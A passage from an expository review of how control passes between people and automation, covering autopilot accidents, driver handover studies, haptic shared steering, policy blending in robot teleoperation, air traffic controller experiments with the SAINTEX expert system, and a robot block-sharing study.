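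Poor feedback also contributed to the Flight 140 crash. Japanese investigators noted that nothing directly warned the crew that the tailplane was moving so far out of position. The crew knew that the go-around mode was on, but apparently did not understand that the autopilot was countering each push. They needed to know what the autopilot was doing with their inputs as well as which mode it was in.

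Any system that treats force on the controls as a request can respond to an accidental nudge, as on Flight 401, or fail to respond to a deliberate push, as on Flight 140. Raising the force threshold makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. An announcement eases this trade-off because pilots can reverse an accidental transfer as soon as they know about it. The three accidents therefore support a fairly low threshold with a clear signal every time someone crosses it.

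### Spoken handover between two drivers

In *Conditionally and highly automated vehicle handover*, Clark, Stanton and Revell studied what people say when they hand over control of a car. Forty drivers, paired with strangers, used a simulator with two steering wheels. One driver in each pair played the automation and handed over to the other, and they swapped roles as control went back and forth. An experimenter tapped the current driver on the shoulder about once a minute to start a handover, and the new driver pressed a button to take control.

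Each pair made 36 handovers. For the first six, they could say whatever they liked. They then tried four set methods. In one, the outgoing driver read out a checklist covering hazards, lane, fuel, speed, exit and next action, and the incoming driver repeated each item. In another, the outgoing driver asked the incoming driver questions based on the checklist, such as what was in the left lane. In a third, the incoming driver asked whatever they wanted to know. The last method was a 60-second countdown with no information about the road. The pairs finished with six more handovers in their own words.

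| Handovers in the drivers' own words | Before the set methods | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Only a notice and a confirmation | 85% | 30% |
| Average kinds of information passed | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| Two or more methods combined | 4% | 25% |

Most pairs announced and acknowledged the transfer without being told to, but rarely passed on anything else. When they did, they usually mentioned speed, other vehicles or the car's position. After using the set methods, they also talked about the weather, traffic and road conditions. They may have learned this from the checklist or become more used to the task, since these handovers always came last.

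Drivers rated the open questions and the countdown as less demanding and more usable than either version of the checklist. Some found it annoying to repeat every checklist item, and nobody repeated them all when they could choose their own method. But eight drivers called the countdown unsafe and seven called it stressful. One said they didn't always check all the information because they felt pressure to take over quickly.

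The effect on driving was small. The car slowed slightly for about two seconds after the handover, whichever method was used. In the first five seconds, it moved sideways more after the checklist questions than after the repeated checklist or the open questions. Clark and colleagues suggest that looking around for the answers may have contributed.

These results favour a brief acknowledgement over repeating everything the other driver has said. They do not show that an announced handover is safer than an unannounced one, because even the countdown announced the transfer. Clark and colleagues also did not measure how well the new drivers understood the traffic, and nobody had to take over in a hurry. In *Designing Interactions in Automated Vehicles*, Clark (2020) went on to develop and test an automated assistant that exchanges messages with the driver.

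### Announcing a transfer without delaying it

Supporters of implicit transfer can find their best reply in the FAA's own circular, under which an instructor skips the three-step exchange when safety requires it. The instructor takes the controls and calmly announces, "I have the flight controls." Because the instructor speaks while taking the controls, the announcement does not delay the transfer. It is still useful, because an anxious student who keeps holding on can be strong enough to stop the instructor from controlling the aircraft.

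Chu and Rouse's computer could also have flashed its symbol as it started work instead of beforehand. This would have removed the delay, although the student would have lost the chance to claim the task first. Even an announcement that comes a second after the transfer leaves little time for mode confusion to do harm. Safety therefore does not usually require both parties to know who has control at every moment.

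Acknowledgement is harder to fit in because it depends on the other party. A party taking control can act first and get the acknowledgement afterwards, but a party giving up control should wait for it, since the receiver may not have heard. The wait is often harmless because the party in control can keep doing the task. It becomes a problem when that party cannot continue for long, as when an automated car asks its driver to take over just before a situation the car cannot handle. Even then, giving up control without an acknowledgement saves no time, because it does not make the driver ready any sooner.

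A machine could take control without asking permission and still announce that it has done so, which would be compatible with nearly all the arguments for both implicit and announced transfer. Sarter and Woods considered a scheme in which every member of the team, human or machine, would have to agree to each input before it took effect. They thought this seemed counterproductive if the automation was meant to reduce the burden on people.

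The remaining disagreement is mainly about who may decide on a transfer and how many announcements a busy person can absorb. Klein and colleagues themselves require teammates to keep the effort of coordination low. One announcement every few minutes takes very little attention, but a system that reassigned tasks every few seconds would make reading its announcements another task. Such a system could announce less or transfer control less often. Chu and Rouse's separate thresholds for starting and stopping help already limit rapid switching.

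## The case for sharing control instead of passing it

The cases for implicit and for announced transfer both assume that control passes at a particular moment. Some researchers think this abruptness is the real problem. A driver who gets the steering back all at once has to take in the traffic and the feel of the car within a few seconds, while already steering. They would have less to catch up on if they had been steering together with the car. Sharing control is meant to reduce the time drivers need to recover, whereas implicit transfer reduces the time spent on the exchange itself.

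In *Haptic shared control*, Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) apply this view mainly to cars. They want the person to stay in control throughout, with continuous feedback from the automation and smooth shifts in authority, instead of being alerted to take back full control at the worst moment.

### Two parties on one steering wheel

In haptic shared control, the person and the machine both apply force to the same steering wheel or stick, and its position steers the vehicle. A motor can act like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the machine's target angle:

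guiding torque = K × (target angle − wheel angle)

K is the stiffness of the spring. Suppose the machine's target is 10 degrees and the driver is holding the wheel at 4. If K is 0.2 newton metres per degree, the driver feels a pull of 1.2 newton metres, and if K rises to 0.5, the pull rises to 3. The driver steers alone at zero stiffness, and the machine steers alone once the spring is too stiff for the driver to overcome. Control can shift gradually between these extremes, and the driver can feel the shift whenever the wheel is away from the machine's target.

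When the machine pulls on the steering wheel, the driver can feel which way it is steering and how strongly, and the machine can measure how hard the driver resists. Drivers can stiffen their arms to resist or relax them to give way, either by reflex or by decision. The steering wheel also stays connected to the road wheels, so the car goes where the steering wheel points, whether the driver or the machine turned it.

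K is difficult to choose. In a 2005 experiment described by Abbink and colleagues, Griffiths and Gillespie found that a guiding wheel improved lane following by at least 30 percent and reduced visual demand by about 29 percent. But when they put obstacles in the lane, drivers with guidance worked harder and hit more obstacles than drivers without it. The spring was pulling them back towards the blocked path.

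Abbink's laboratory tried two remedies. In the first, the machine switches its target to the next lane when the traffic allows it and the driver pushes firmly enough. This feels like pushing the car over a small hill, and using the turn indicator reduces the effort needed. The second remedy is for an object that appears suddenly in the car's path. The machine reduces the wheel's stiffness around the angle that leads into the object. In an extreme case it makes the stiffness negative, so the driver would need effort to keep going straight. Once the driver chooses a side, the machine helps with the manoeuvre. In a simulator, drivers crashed less often and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner with this system than without support.

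The machine can also change K by itself. One lane-keeping system stiffened the wheel as the car drifted towards the edge of its lane. Drivers kept to the lane better and steered less, but they sometimes pushed against the wheel, probably because the system's path through a bend differed from the one they would have taken.

Most of these experiments compared shared control with unaided driving, not with automation that trades control. Abbink and colleagues expected drivers who share control to keep their skills and catch the automation's errors more easily, but acknowledged that nobody had yet proved this.

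### How a blend moves control without a signal

Control can also shift by degrees when the two parties don't touch the same device. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, studied robot arms that a person steers from a distance. They show that many kinds of assistance follow one rule, which they call policy blending:

executed command = (1 − a) × person's command + a × machine's command

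This is the earlier steering formula with both switches on and weights that add up to 1. The machine predicts what the person is reaching for, works out how to get there, and sets a according to its confidence in the prediction. One simple measure of confidence uses the distance d to the predicted object:

confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. Suppose that D is 40 centimetres and that a equals the confidence. The table gives the arm's speed when the person commands 10 centimetres per second to the right, first with a machine that agrees and then with one that has predicted the wrong object and commands the same speed to the left.

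| Distance to predicted object | a | Machine agrees | Machine disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 0 | 10 cm/s right | 10 cm/s right |
| 30 cm | 0.25 | 10 cm/s right | 5 cm/s right |
| 20 cm | 0.5 | 10 cm/s right | stationary |
| 10 cm | 0.75 | 10 cm/s right | 5 cm/s left |
| 4 cm | 0.9 | 10 cm/s right | 8 cm/s left |

While the person and the machine agree, control passes almost entirely to the machine without changing the arm's movement. The person can discover the transfer only when they want a different movement, and by then they have little influence left. At a = 0.9, they would have to command 90 centimetres per second to the right just to hold the arm still.

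A driver whose steering wheel applies guiding forces would feel a disagreement with the automation in their hands, while a person whose commands are blended with the automation's may have to work it out from what the robot does. Abbink and colleagues object to mixing inputs in aircraft on similar grounds, because pilots cannot easily tell what the automation is contributing, which makes it hard to know when or how to disagree with it.

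Blending can also produce an action that matches neither input. If a driver steers left around a pedestrian and the machine steers equally hard to the right, an even blend sends the car straight at the pedestrian. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) addresses this by training a robot to recognise points where it has several reasonable options, such as two ways round an obstacle, and to give the person more authority there. The softened steering wheel works on the same principle.

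Dragan and Srinivasa tested two ways of setting a, the robot's share of control. The timid version increased a with the robot's confidence in its prediction of the target object, up to a limit, and never took over fully. The aggressive version took over as soon as confidence passed a threshold. Eight students moved their own arms in front of a tracking system to make the robot grasp one of two objects. The researchers made the prediction right in half the tasks and wrong in the other half, and made some objects harder to reach.

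The aggressive version took 19.4 seconds longer on average, mainly because it was slow to recover from a wrong prediction. When the prediction was right and the object was hard to reach, it was faster for every participant. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive assistance would save time overall if the robot was wrong in less than 16 percent of cases. This break-even point for inferred transfer is rough, since it comes from one task and eight people.

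When the robot headed for the wrong object, participants quickly moved against it, which lowered its confidence and gave them back control. They could therefore override it without a command, although doing so slowed them down. More troubling, some participants followed the aggressive robot's motion without realising that they were not in control, and thought it matched their own movements very well. This is the kind of mode confusion we would expect from the table's third column. The confusion did no harm in those trials because the robot's prediction was right.

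Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* that the blend should depend on the robot's confidence in its own prediction, its confidence in the user, and even who the user is. If the person is pursuing a goal that is not on the robot's list, however, any help will hinder them. The robot in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) detects when none of its known goals explains the person's input, then returns control and learns the new goal by observing.

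### Inferring from force who wants to lead

A machine that shares a handle with a person can use the force the person applies to infer who should lead. *Haptic Negotiation and Role Exchange for Collaboration in Virtual Environments* (Oguz, Kucukyilmaz and colleagues, 2010) tested this with a computer game. Players used a force-feedback handle to tilt a virtual board and roll a ball into eight targets in a set order. The computer could pull the ball towards the next target.

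The researchers assumed that players who push hard want to lead and players who push lightly want help. They first measured each player's average force without guidance, and how much it varied, and used these to set an upper and a lower threshold. Players began in the dominant role, with slight assistance. If a player's force stayed below the lower threshold for 90 percent of half a second, the computer's influence grew over the next second until it equalled the player's. Sustained force above the upper threshold reversed the change. The computer applied this rule separately to each of the board's two directions of tilt, so it could help with one and leave the other to the player.

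Oguz and colleagues compared this role exchange against no guidance and against constant, equal guidance. Role exchange did not do best on every measure, and accuracy traded off against the player's effort. The researchers thought its main advantage was that the interaction felt more personal and human-like.

Kucukyilmaz, Sezgin and Basdogan (2012), in *Intention Recognition for Dynamic Role Exchange in Haptic Collaboration*, made the game harder and let the computer become the dominant partner. Players had to keep the ball on each of four targets for a count of ten. Each target lay between two pits, and falling into one undid all the player's progress. The pits were meant to be where players would want help.

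The player and the computer each pulled the ball through a virtual spring. The stiffness of the two springs always added up to the same total, and the player's share could range from 90 to 10 percent. The thresholds were now the player's average force plus or minus one standard deviation, which the computer updated during play. To hand over control, a player had to keep their force below the lower threshold for more than 80 percent of a half-second window, after which the stiffness shifted over 750 milliseconds. Kucukyilmaz and colleagues chose that period because it is longer than the roughly 400 milliseconds people typically need to react and complete a reaching movement.

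Role exchange improved task performance and joint efficiency compared with a constant equal split, but a computer that took control near every pit and ignored the player's force might have done just as well. The comparison also doesn't show whether players would have done better using a button to transfer control. Role exchange takes 1.25 seconds, with half a second of evidence followed by a 750-millisecond shift, which is about as long as it takes to say "I have the flight controls."

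With the half-second requirement, a brief knock would not count as a request, a safeguard the autopilot on Eastern Flight 401 lacked. But a light touch is still ambiguous. A player may ease off because the ball is already rolling the right way, and the computer will treat this as a request to hand over control.

In earlier work, Kucukyilmaz and colleagues had found that some players who knew nothing about the mechanism did not understand that their share of control was changing, so they added explicit cues. Two icons, one for each partner, grew and shrank with their shares of control. The handle buzzed while control was passing to the computer, then trembled slowly for as long as the computer was dominant. In pilot tests, bars showing the shares did not attract players' attention, and sounds were also ineffective.

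With the cues, players became aware of the role exchange and used it to their advantage. They also had a stronger sense of interaction and were more convinced that the computer was helping. Kucukyilmaz's thesis, *Haptic role allocation and intention negotiation in human-robot collaboration*, reports that users found role exchange acceptable only when it was smooth and transparent. Sharing control therefore doesn't remove the need for announcements. A gradual transfer can be announced with a signal that changes just as gradually.

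### Sharing against trading in driving

In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) wrote up a debate they had held in front of their students for ten years. Abbink argued for haptic shared control and de Winter for traded control. Petermeijer then tried to settle the matter.

Abbink's strongest evidence was an experiment in which a sensor failed just before a bend and the automation stopped steering without warning. Every driver who had been relying on the automation left the road, while those who had been sharing control stayed in their lane. They already had their hands on the wheel and were steering, so they had little control to regain. Abbink thought that trading control works in aviation because pilots are well trained and usually have time to spare, whereas drivers are mostly amateurs who may have only a moment.

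However, the failure also transferred control without warning, which may explain part of the difference. Drivers who had traded control might have done better with a warning. De Winter made a different objection, that a complete sensor failure at the worst possible moment is rare. Still, an automated car cannot warn of a failure it has not detected, and a driver who is already steering is a safeguard then.

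De Winter replied that keeping the driver involved also keeps the driver's mistakes. He relied on a simulator study of emergency steering around a pedestrian. In some trials the automation steered correctly and in others it steered into oncoming traffic. De Winter calculated the number of crashes to expect in 1,000 emergencies if the automation did the right thing in 99 percent of them:

| Who steers in the emergency | Expected crashes per 1,000 |
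|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Shared control, strong guidance | 55 |
| Shared control, weak guidance | 228 |

According to de Winter, automation alone would still be the better option even if it steered into traffic in a quarter of emergencies. Abbink wanted to exclude emergency systems from the debate because they act only at the last moment and do what drivers cannot. De Winter thought this merely removed the counterexample by definition.

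The calculation is a good argument for letting a machine take over fully when the right manoeuvre is clear and there is no time to correct a mistake, but a weaker one against sharing control in ordinary driving. It also leaves out false alarms. A system that swerves for a pedestrian who isn't there creates an emergency, and a driver who could hold the wheel straight would then be valuable.

Sharing control brings small gains in routine driving. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road strayed an average of 8.7 centimetres from the centre of the lane without help and 7.4 centimetres with haptic guidance. They also drove faster with guidance, at 113 kilometres per hour instead of 106, which could cancel out the benefit. De Winter pointed out that automation already keeps to a lane more accurately than people do, so accuracy alone is a poor reason to keep a person steering.

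Conflict is a more serious drawback. If the car starts to change lanes and the driver wants to stay, they push against each other until one gives way. Predicting what the driver wants will prevent only some of these conflicts. Drivers trusted adaptive cruise control more than commercial lane-keeping systems that turn the wheel, partly because they found the lane-keeping systems uncomfortable, and a driver who switches the system off gets no benefit from it. Sharing control can also cause mode confusion. When driver and machine agree, or when the driver is holding the wheel loosely, the forces may be too small to feel, so the driver cannot tell whether the system is on. Cars with such systems use status lights and warnings for this reason.

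Trading control also annoys drivers when the automation is wrong. On a test track, Petermeijer and colleagues compared traded and shared control, using the same control algorithm for both, in a car that followed a path very close to a parked car. Under traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. Under shared control, they could correct the path without switching it off, but had to push against the wheel. Drivers preferred sharing in these conditions. Petermeijer cautioned that there was little evidence for Abbink's claim that physical involvement keeps drivers mentally involved. After months of use, a driver might hold the wheel without paying attention.

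Sharing also makes it harder to say who was responsible for a crash. When control is traded, investigators can start from a record of who had it at the time. Under sharing, both parties were steering, and the car may have followed a path that neither would have taken alone. Abbink proposed that drivers share control for as long as the law holds them responsible when the automation fails, and trade it once the manufacturer accepts responsibility. This is reasonable if the driver can easily overpower the guidance on the wheel. But stiffer guidance makes it less fair to blame the driver for where the car went, and in the emergency study stiff guidance was much safer than weak guidance.

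Petermeijer proposed choosing between trading control, sharing it and manual driving according to how complex the surroundings are. On a motorway, the automation can usually recognise its limits early and give the driver plenty of time to take over, so trading is safe and lets the driver rest. In more complex traffic, nobody knows the time budget beforehand, so control should be shared, because a driver who is already steering can correct an error as it happens. In the most complex surroundings, such as crowded city centres, the driver should steer alone. The three researchers agreed on this, although the performance curves they drew to illustrate it were hypothetical. A car that followed the rule would still have to switch between trading, sharing and manual driving as the road changed, and each switch would be a transfer that someone has to start and the driver has to notice.

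## Experiments that compared the two directly

An experiment can show whether a machine should decide on a transfer itself or wait for a command only if people do the same task both ways. Comparing the machine's help with no help cannot answer this question. Nine French air traffic controllers worked both ways in the simulator where SAINTEX could take over simple conflicts.

### Nine controllers and an expert system

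The simulator was the first version of the SPECTRA platform. One radar controller managed an imaginary sector of airspace, with 40 to 50 aircraft an hour and about 20 conflicts. Lemoine and colleagues made the traffic this heavy so that the controllers would need help. Each controller worked through three different scenarios: one without SAINTEX, one in the explicit mode and one in the implicit mode.

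In the explicit mode, the controller pressed a button to hand a conflict to SAINTEX. In the implicit mode, the software handed conflicts over when the traffic became too demanding.

The researchers measured safety as the number of near misses divided by the number of conflicts, and economy as the fuel each aircraft burned compared with what it should have burned in theory. The controllers rated their workload with TLX, a questionnaire about mental, physical and time demands, effort, stress and performance.

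Eight of the nine controllers found the scenario without SAINTEX the hardest, and they performed worse in it. The implicit mode appeared to be the safest. Four controllers reported a lower workload in the implicit mode, and four reported a lower workload in the explicit mode. Still, the controllers disliked the implicit mode because they could not change the allocation when SAINTEX's solution was not the best.

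The lead researcher's later thesis, *Coopération Hommes-Machines dans les procédés complexes* (Lemoine Pacaux, 1998), reports that the nine controllers left far fewer conflicts unresolved in the implicit mode, which gave them more time to watch the rest of the traffic and refine their solutions. They accepted that this mode worked better, but were frustrated that they could not take a conflict back, especially because they would be legally responsible for any error.

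Although this looks like good support for Rouse's argument that busy people have little capacity left for instructing a machine, the controllers who preferred one mode for its workload were evenly split between the two. The split does not support Lemoine and colleagues' conclusion that the explicit mode added to the workload by giving the controller two jobs, resolving conflicts and planning who should resolve them. Half of these controllers apparently found deciding for themselves less of a burden than accepting the machine's decisions.

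### Other explanations for the safety result

Because the modes differed in reversibility as well as in who decided, SPECTRA tested only two of the four possible combinations.

| | Controller can take the conflict back | Controller cannot take it back |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller decides** | Explicit mode | Not tested |
| **Machine decides** | Not tested | Implicit mode |

The designers made the machine's allocations final so that later changes would not upset plans the controller had already made. Controllers complained mainly about this finality. They might have been happy to let the machine decide if they could have overruled it. Finality may also have contributed to the safety result, since a controller who cannot take a conflict back has no reason to keep reconsidering it. We cannot tell without results for the two missing combinations.

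Because allocations were final, controllers could also be left with conflicts that SAINTEX could have solved. A controller might start on a simple conflict during a quiet spell, then be overloaded when a conflict that SAINTEX could not solve appeared, because the simple one could no longer be handed over. The allocation rule was at fault because it considered only the demands of the moment, and a better rule might have made the implicit mode look even better.

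The amount of work that SAINTEX did also matters. Lemoine and colleagues found that the larger the share of conflicts it received, the better the safety measure. Some of this is simple arithmetic. Suppose that SAINTEX resolves every conflict it receives, that it receives a share s of them, and that the controller lets a fraction q of the remainder end in a near miss. Then

near misses per conflict = q × (1 − s)

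If q is 0.2, raising SAINTEX's share from a quarter to a half reduces the measure from 0.15 to 0.10, even though the controller is no better at the job. The benefit would still be real, because fewer aircraft would come too close. Busy people may well hand over less work than they should, and automatic handover would correct this. But a controller who pressed the button more often in the explicit mode might have got the same benefit.

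Results from six trainees provide some evidence for this. The trainees were civil aviation engineers with little experience in a real control room, and their results were the opposite of the certified controllers'.

| | Performed better in | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Nine certified controllers | Implicit mode | Explicit mode |
| Six trainees | Explicit mode | Implicit mode |

Lemoine Pacaux explains that in the explicit mode the trainees could give SAINTEX more conflicts and concentrate on the rest of the traffic. The amount delegated may therefore have mattered more than who did the delegating. The trainees nevertheless preferred the implicit mode, because it relieved them of allocating conflicts. Both groups preferred the mode in which they did worse, which is a reason not to choose a mode by asking people which one they like.

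The order of the runs is another weakness. Everyone worked without help first, then in the explicit mode and finally in the implicit mode. Lemoine Pacaux cautions that this order did not cancel out the effect of growing familiarity with the tools. The controllers had already practised in two runs before they reached the implicit mode, but their two hours of training had been in the explicit mode, which should have helped them there. Practice alone cannot easily explain the safety result, because the trainees used the modes in the same order and did not do best in the last one.

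Lemoine and colleagues report no statistical test. If SAINTEX had made no difference to workload, and each controller had been equally likely to find any of the three runs the hardest, at least eight of the nine would have picked the unaided run only about once in a thousand experiments. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but practice is a possible one because the unaided run always came first. The evidence for a difference between the two modes is much weaker. Workload was split evenly, and the safety advantage is an impression from a graph of a few dozen runs at most. This is reason enough to hypothesize that machine-decided transfer helps experienced controllers in dense traffic, but not to treat it as a general rule.

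SPECTRA also provides little evidence about how much time a command takes. Selecting a conflict and pressing a button is quick, so the implicit mode probably saved the controllers more effort in deciding than in communicating. A machine could save them much of the effort of deciding by recommending an allocation and letting them reject it.

### Letting a colleague decide

French air traffic controllers work in pairs. The radar controller talks to the pilots and resolves conflicts. A planning controller, whom the French call the organic controller, coordinates with neighbouring sectors and tries to keep the radar controller from being overloaded. SPECTRA V2 included the planning controller, whom the first version of SPECTRA had left out.

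Rouse assumes that the person who needs help also has to ask for it. This is no longer true with two controllers, because the planning controller can see that the radar controller will soon be overloaded and hand some conflicts to SAINTEX beforehand. The radar controller then gets help without giving a command, but a person has still decided on it.

Lemoine and colleagues compared three arrangements. In one, the planning and radar controllers worked without SAINTEX. In the explicit mode, the planning controller allocated the solvable conflicts. In the "assisted explicit" mode, a program called PLAF made the first allocation, and the planning controller could overrule it and return a conflict to the radar controller. PLAF's display showed the basis for its allocations by joining conflicting aircraft with a red line and shading each period when it predicted that the radar controller would be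 overloaded.

PLAF looked ahead instead of waiting for overload to occur. It described each task by the earliest time r at which the controller could start it, the time d by which the controller had to finish it, and the time p that it would take. A task can fit into the available time only if

p ≤ d − r

A controller may have enough time for either of two tasks but not for both. Suppose that two conflicts each need three minutes of the radar controller's attention, and both must be handled between 10:00 and 10:05. Together they need six minutes, so PLAF would assign one of them to SAINTEX, provided that SAINTEX could solve it. The calculation assumed that a person finishes one demanding task before starting another. SAINTEX could work on several at once.

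This corrected a fault of the earlier implicit mode, which could not help a controller who had already started on a simple conflict when a hard one appeared. The simple conflict could now go to SAINTEX before the controller started on it, but only if PLAF predicted the hard one in time.

Three pairs of qualified controllers took part at a control centre in eastern France, with traffic of about 60 aircraft an hour based on real flights. Each pair worked under the three arrangements in a different order, whereas the earlier experiment had used a fixed order. The members of each pair also swapped roles.

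The radar controllers all preferred to have the planning controller allocate conflicts, because the planning controller had more information, had it earlier and perhaps had more time. They trusted their colleague's decisions and usually left the allocated conflicts with SAINTEX. In the earlier experiment, when the software allocated conflicts on its own, nobody trusted it in the same way.

The radar controllers delegated about a third of the traffic to SAINTEX but kept checking what it was doing, as they said they did with their existing automatic systems. Delegating a conflict therefore freed only part of the attention needed to resolve it. Reading PLAF's explanations also took attention. Two of the three planning controllers used PLAF's display to detect conflicts and follow changes in the traffic, but only one radar controller in three found time to look at it.

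These findings come from the controllers' answers to questionnaires, so they are evidence about acceptance, not safety. SPECTRA V2 also had no arrangement in which the software decided and nobody could overrule it. The experiment is best read as showing a third option besides making the busy person ask and letting the machine decide. That option requires a second person with time to spare, such as the planning controller, so it is not available to a driver alone in a car.

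The controllers had more basic criticisms of SAINTEX itself. They thought it useless in the traffic of the time, which had too few conflicts to justify handing any over to it, and unusable in a real control room, because it did not account for weather, military zones or aircraft breakdowns. Even within the simulation, its solutions made aircraft burn more fuel and take longer, and the planning controllers wanted to be able to change when it gave orders or how it resolved a conflict.

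### Who defines the problem

Hoc and Debernard (2003), in *Conception de la répartition dynamique d'activités entre opérateur humain et machine*, looked back over all three methods (implicit, explicit and assisted explicit) and argued that the trouble began before allocation, when the machine divided the traffic into problems. It did this badly, and its division interfered with the controllers' own understanding of the situation.

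Suppose that SAINTEX proposes to turn one aircraft away from another, and that the controller was about to send a third aircraft into the space this turn would use. The controller sees a single problem involving all three aircraft, while SAINTEX treats the first two as a complete problem that it can solve. SPECTRA's designers had tried to prevent this by classifying a conflict as unsolvable for SAINTEX if it interacted with any other flight. But the software could detect interactions only from the flights' positions and plans, not from what the controller intended to do next.

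This criticism applies to the explicit mode as much as to the implicit one. A controller who pressed the button could choose only from the machine's list of conflicts. The comparison therefore did not vary this restriction, which may have limited both modes.

Hoc and Debernard proposed that the controller define the problem and then delegate particular functions to the machine. For example, a controller might specify that one aircraft should pass behind another and leave the machine to work out the turn and give the order. This is more explicit than anything in SPECTRA, and it should prevent the machine from solving the wrong problem. But it also takes longer than pressing a button, so Rouse's objection applies in full.

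One way to reduce that burden is to let people describe problems as part of their ordinary work. The research group later developed a common work space to support cooperation between controllers and between people and machines, along with tools for delegating tasks. Debernard, Guiost and colleagues had professional air traffic controllers evaluate these principles (*Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems*, 2009). If controllers already use such a work space to tell each other which aircraft belong together, the machine can use the same information without separate instructions.

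### Allocations that controllers can reverse

Recent work on air traffic control has mostly kept the option that SPECTRA's implicit mode lacked. In *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, an exploratory experiment with six controllers, de Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) gave each controller a different suggested division of flights between themselves and the automation. The controllers could delegate any flight or take it back at any time during a 90-minute run. They allocated whole flights instead of conflicts, so they did not depend on how the automation distinguished one conflict from another.

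Five of the six spoke favourably of a scheme that initially assigned every flight to the automation, as long as the automation worked well and they could take over at any time. This fairly strongly supports the view that the French controllers had objected to the machine's decision being final, not to its making the first decision. Four also praised the opposite scheme, which initially assigned every flight to them and let them choose what to delegate and when. Controllers may care less about the initial allocation than about being able to change it.

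The controllers used this freedom in fairly consistent ways. They all agreed that a person should handle complex climbing and descending flights. Of the flights that entered and left at the same altitude, 70 percent were under automation for at least 95 percent of their time in the airspace, compared with half of the flights that had to change altitude. But three controllers rejected outright dividing flights by geographical sector, as they thought the choice should depend on the situation.

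De Rooij and colleagues did not compare the safety of these schemes, and could not have done so with six controllers who had six different starting points. The freedom to take over also has a limit that does not show up in opinions about it. If a controller is coping only because the automation is handling most of the flights, the right to take them all back is of little use when the automation fails. Lemoine Pacaux warned against giving a machine tasks that the operator could not take back.

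*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes CODA, an assistant with three modes. It asks before taking control in some cases but not in others.

| Mode | What CODA does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors the situation and provides information | Performs the tasks |
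| Proactive-Light | Recommends an action and waits | Confirms or rejects it |
| Proactive-Strong | Starts the action and announces it | Can veto it |

CODA selects a mode based on traffic, task load and an estimate of the controller's readiness, which may use signals such as brain activity and heart rhythm. Like PLAF, it uses predictions of the near future as well as current conditions. In its strongest mode, the machine decides and the controller can reverse the decision, a combination that the first SPECTRA experiment left out. The display shows who has each task, so the transfer is announced.

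CODA may take over only non-critical supporting tasks. The controller must still keep aircraft apart and resolve conflicts, which are SAINTEX's only tasks. This restriction makes a wrong transfer much less dangerous, but it also means that work on CODA cannot resolve the safety question that arose with SPECTRA. Veyrié and colleagues developed their requirements in workshops with expert controllers. They present lower workload as a design aim, not a demonstrated result.

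### Eight ways to give a robot a block

In the air traffic experiments, software decided on transfers by estimating traffic or workload, not by guessing what the controller wanted, so these experiments provide little evidence about inferred transfer. Greenstein and colleagues had studied it in 1986 by comparing explicit communication with a computer's model of its operator. *Grip-that-there* (Mahadevan, Sousa and colleagues, 2021) compared four explicit and four implicit ways of deciding which blocks a robot arm should pick up.

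| Technique | Type | How the robot gets a block |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Explicit | The person says the block's number |
| Menu | Explicit | The person touches or points at the block and chooses from a menu |
| Pushing | Explicit | The person pushes the block towards the robot |
| Fixed territories | Explicit | The person moves the block into the robot's part of the table |
| Proactive | Implicit | The robot takes the block nearest its gripper |
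| Distance | Implicit | The robot takes the block nearest its base |
| Gaze | Implicit | The robot avoids areas where the person has been looking |
| Proximity | Implicit | The robot avoids areas where the person has been picking up blocks |

Sixteen people each used all eight techniques in virtual reality, in varying orders. In each trial, the person and the robot built four stacks of four blocks. Only the person could place yellow blocks and only the robot could place black ones. The robot's software did not have this information, so it could waste time trying to pick up a yellow block, which the researchers counted as an error. In some trials the partners had to alternate colours within a stack, and in others each had their own stacks.

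The menu was slower than every other technique, and pushing was slower than everything except the menu. No other differences in overall completion time were significant. Commands therefore slowed completion when they were awkward to give, but voice and fixed territories were not significantly slower than any of the four implicit techniques. An average over the four explicit techniques would mostly reflect the poor designs of the menu and pushing.

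Fixed territories did well partly because people could move several blocks into the robot's area in quick succession, so the robot always had something to do. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with the robot Nexi, people ordered each bag separately and spent much longer waiting. The block-stacking result suggests that batching commands can avoid much of that delay without the robot inferring anything.

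Voice had an unfair advantage because an experimenter listened to the participants and pressed the right key. The robot therefore never misheard a number, whereas real speech recognition would have been less reliable. The robot's eight blocks were also easy to keep track of. Voice was the favourite technique of 11 of the 16 participants, but fewer might have preferred it if the robot had regularly fetched the wrong block.

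The implicit techniques led to more mistaken attempts at yellow blocks. For distance, gaze and proximity, these errors were more common when the partners built stacks together and people had to follow the shared stack while moving their own blocks out of the robot's way. Inference from these cues was therefore less reliable when the work required more coordination, which is also when people would most like to avoid giving commands.

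Gaze had a further problem, because people also look at things just to check on them. A participant who looked at the robot's blocks to check on its progress could stop it from picking them up. One said that they checked on the robot less often because they worried about "accidentally giving the robot the wrong instructions". A driver or pilot who checked on the automation less often would lose some of the awareness they need to take over safely.

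Others learned the rule and used it deliberately. One participant stared at a fixed point, moved all their own blocks towards it and pushed the rest away. The participant was now commanding the robot through a system designed to make commands unnecessary. This suggests that an implicit technique can become explicit with practice if its rule is simple enough to learn. The virtual table helped these participants by colouring each partner's areas, which made even the inferred allocations visible.

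Participants felt more in control with the explicit techniques, which received the higher rating in 47 of 64 paired answers, against 9 for the implicit ones. The implicit techniques were rated higher for working in parallel, by 32 to 20. The difference in control is large enough to take seriously. The difference in parallel work is doubtful, because its p-value was only just at the usual cut-off of .05 and the test treated the 64 answers as if each came from a different person, when 16 people gave four each. Ratings of ease and efficiency did not differ significantly.

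The study is seriously limited as a test of transfer under time pressure because the robot was slower than the people. Participants spent a large part of each trial idle whichever technique they used, so they had time to give the robot commands. Rouse's argument concerns people with no time to spare, and giving commands might have hurt performance much more if the participants had also had a second urgent task.

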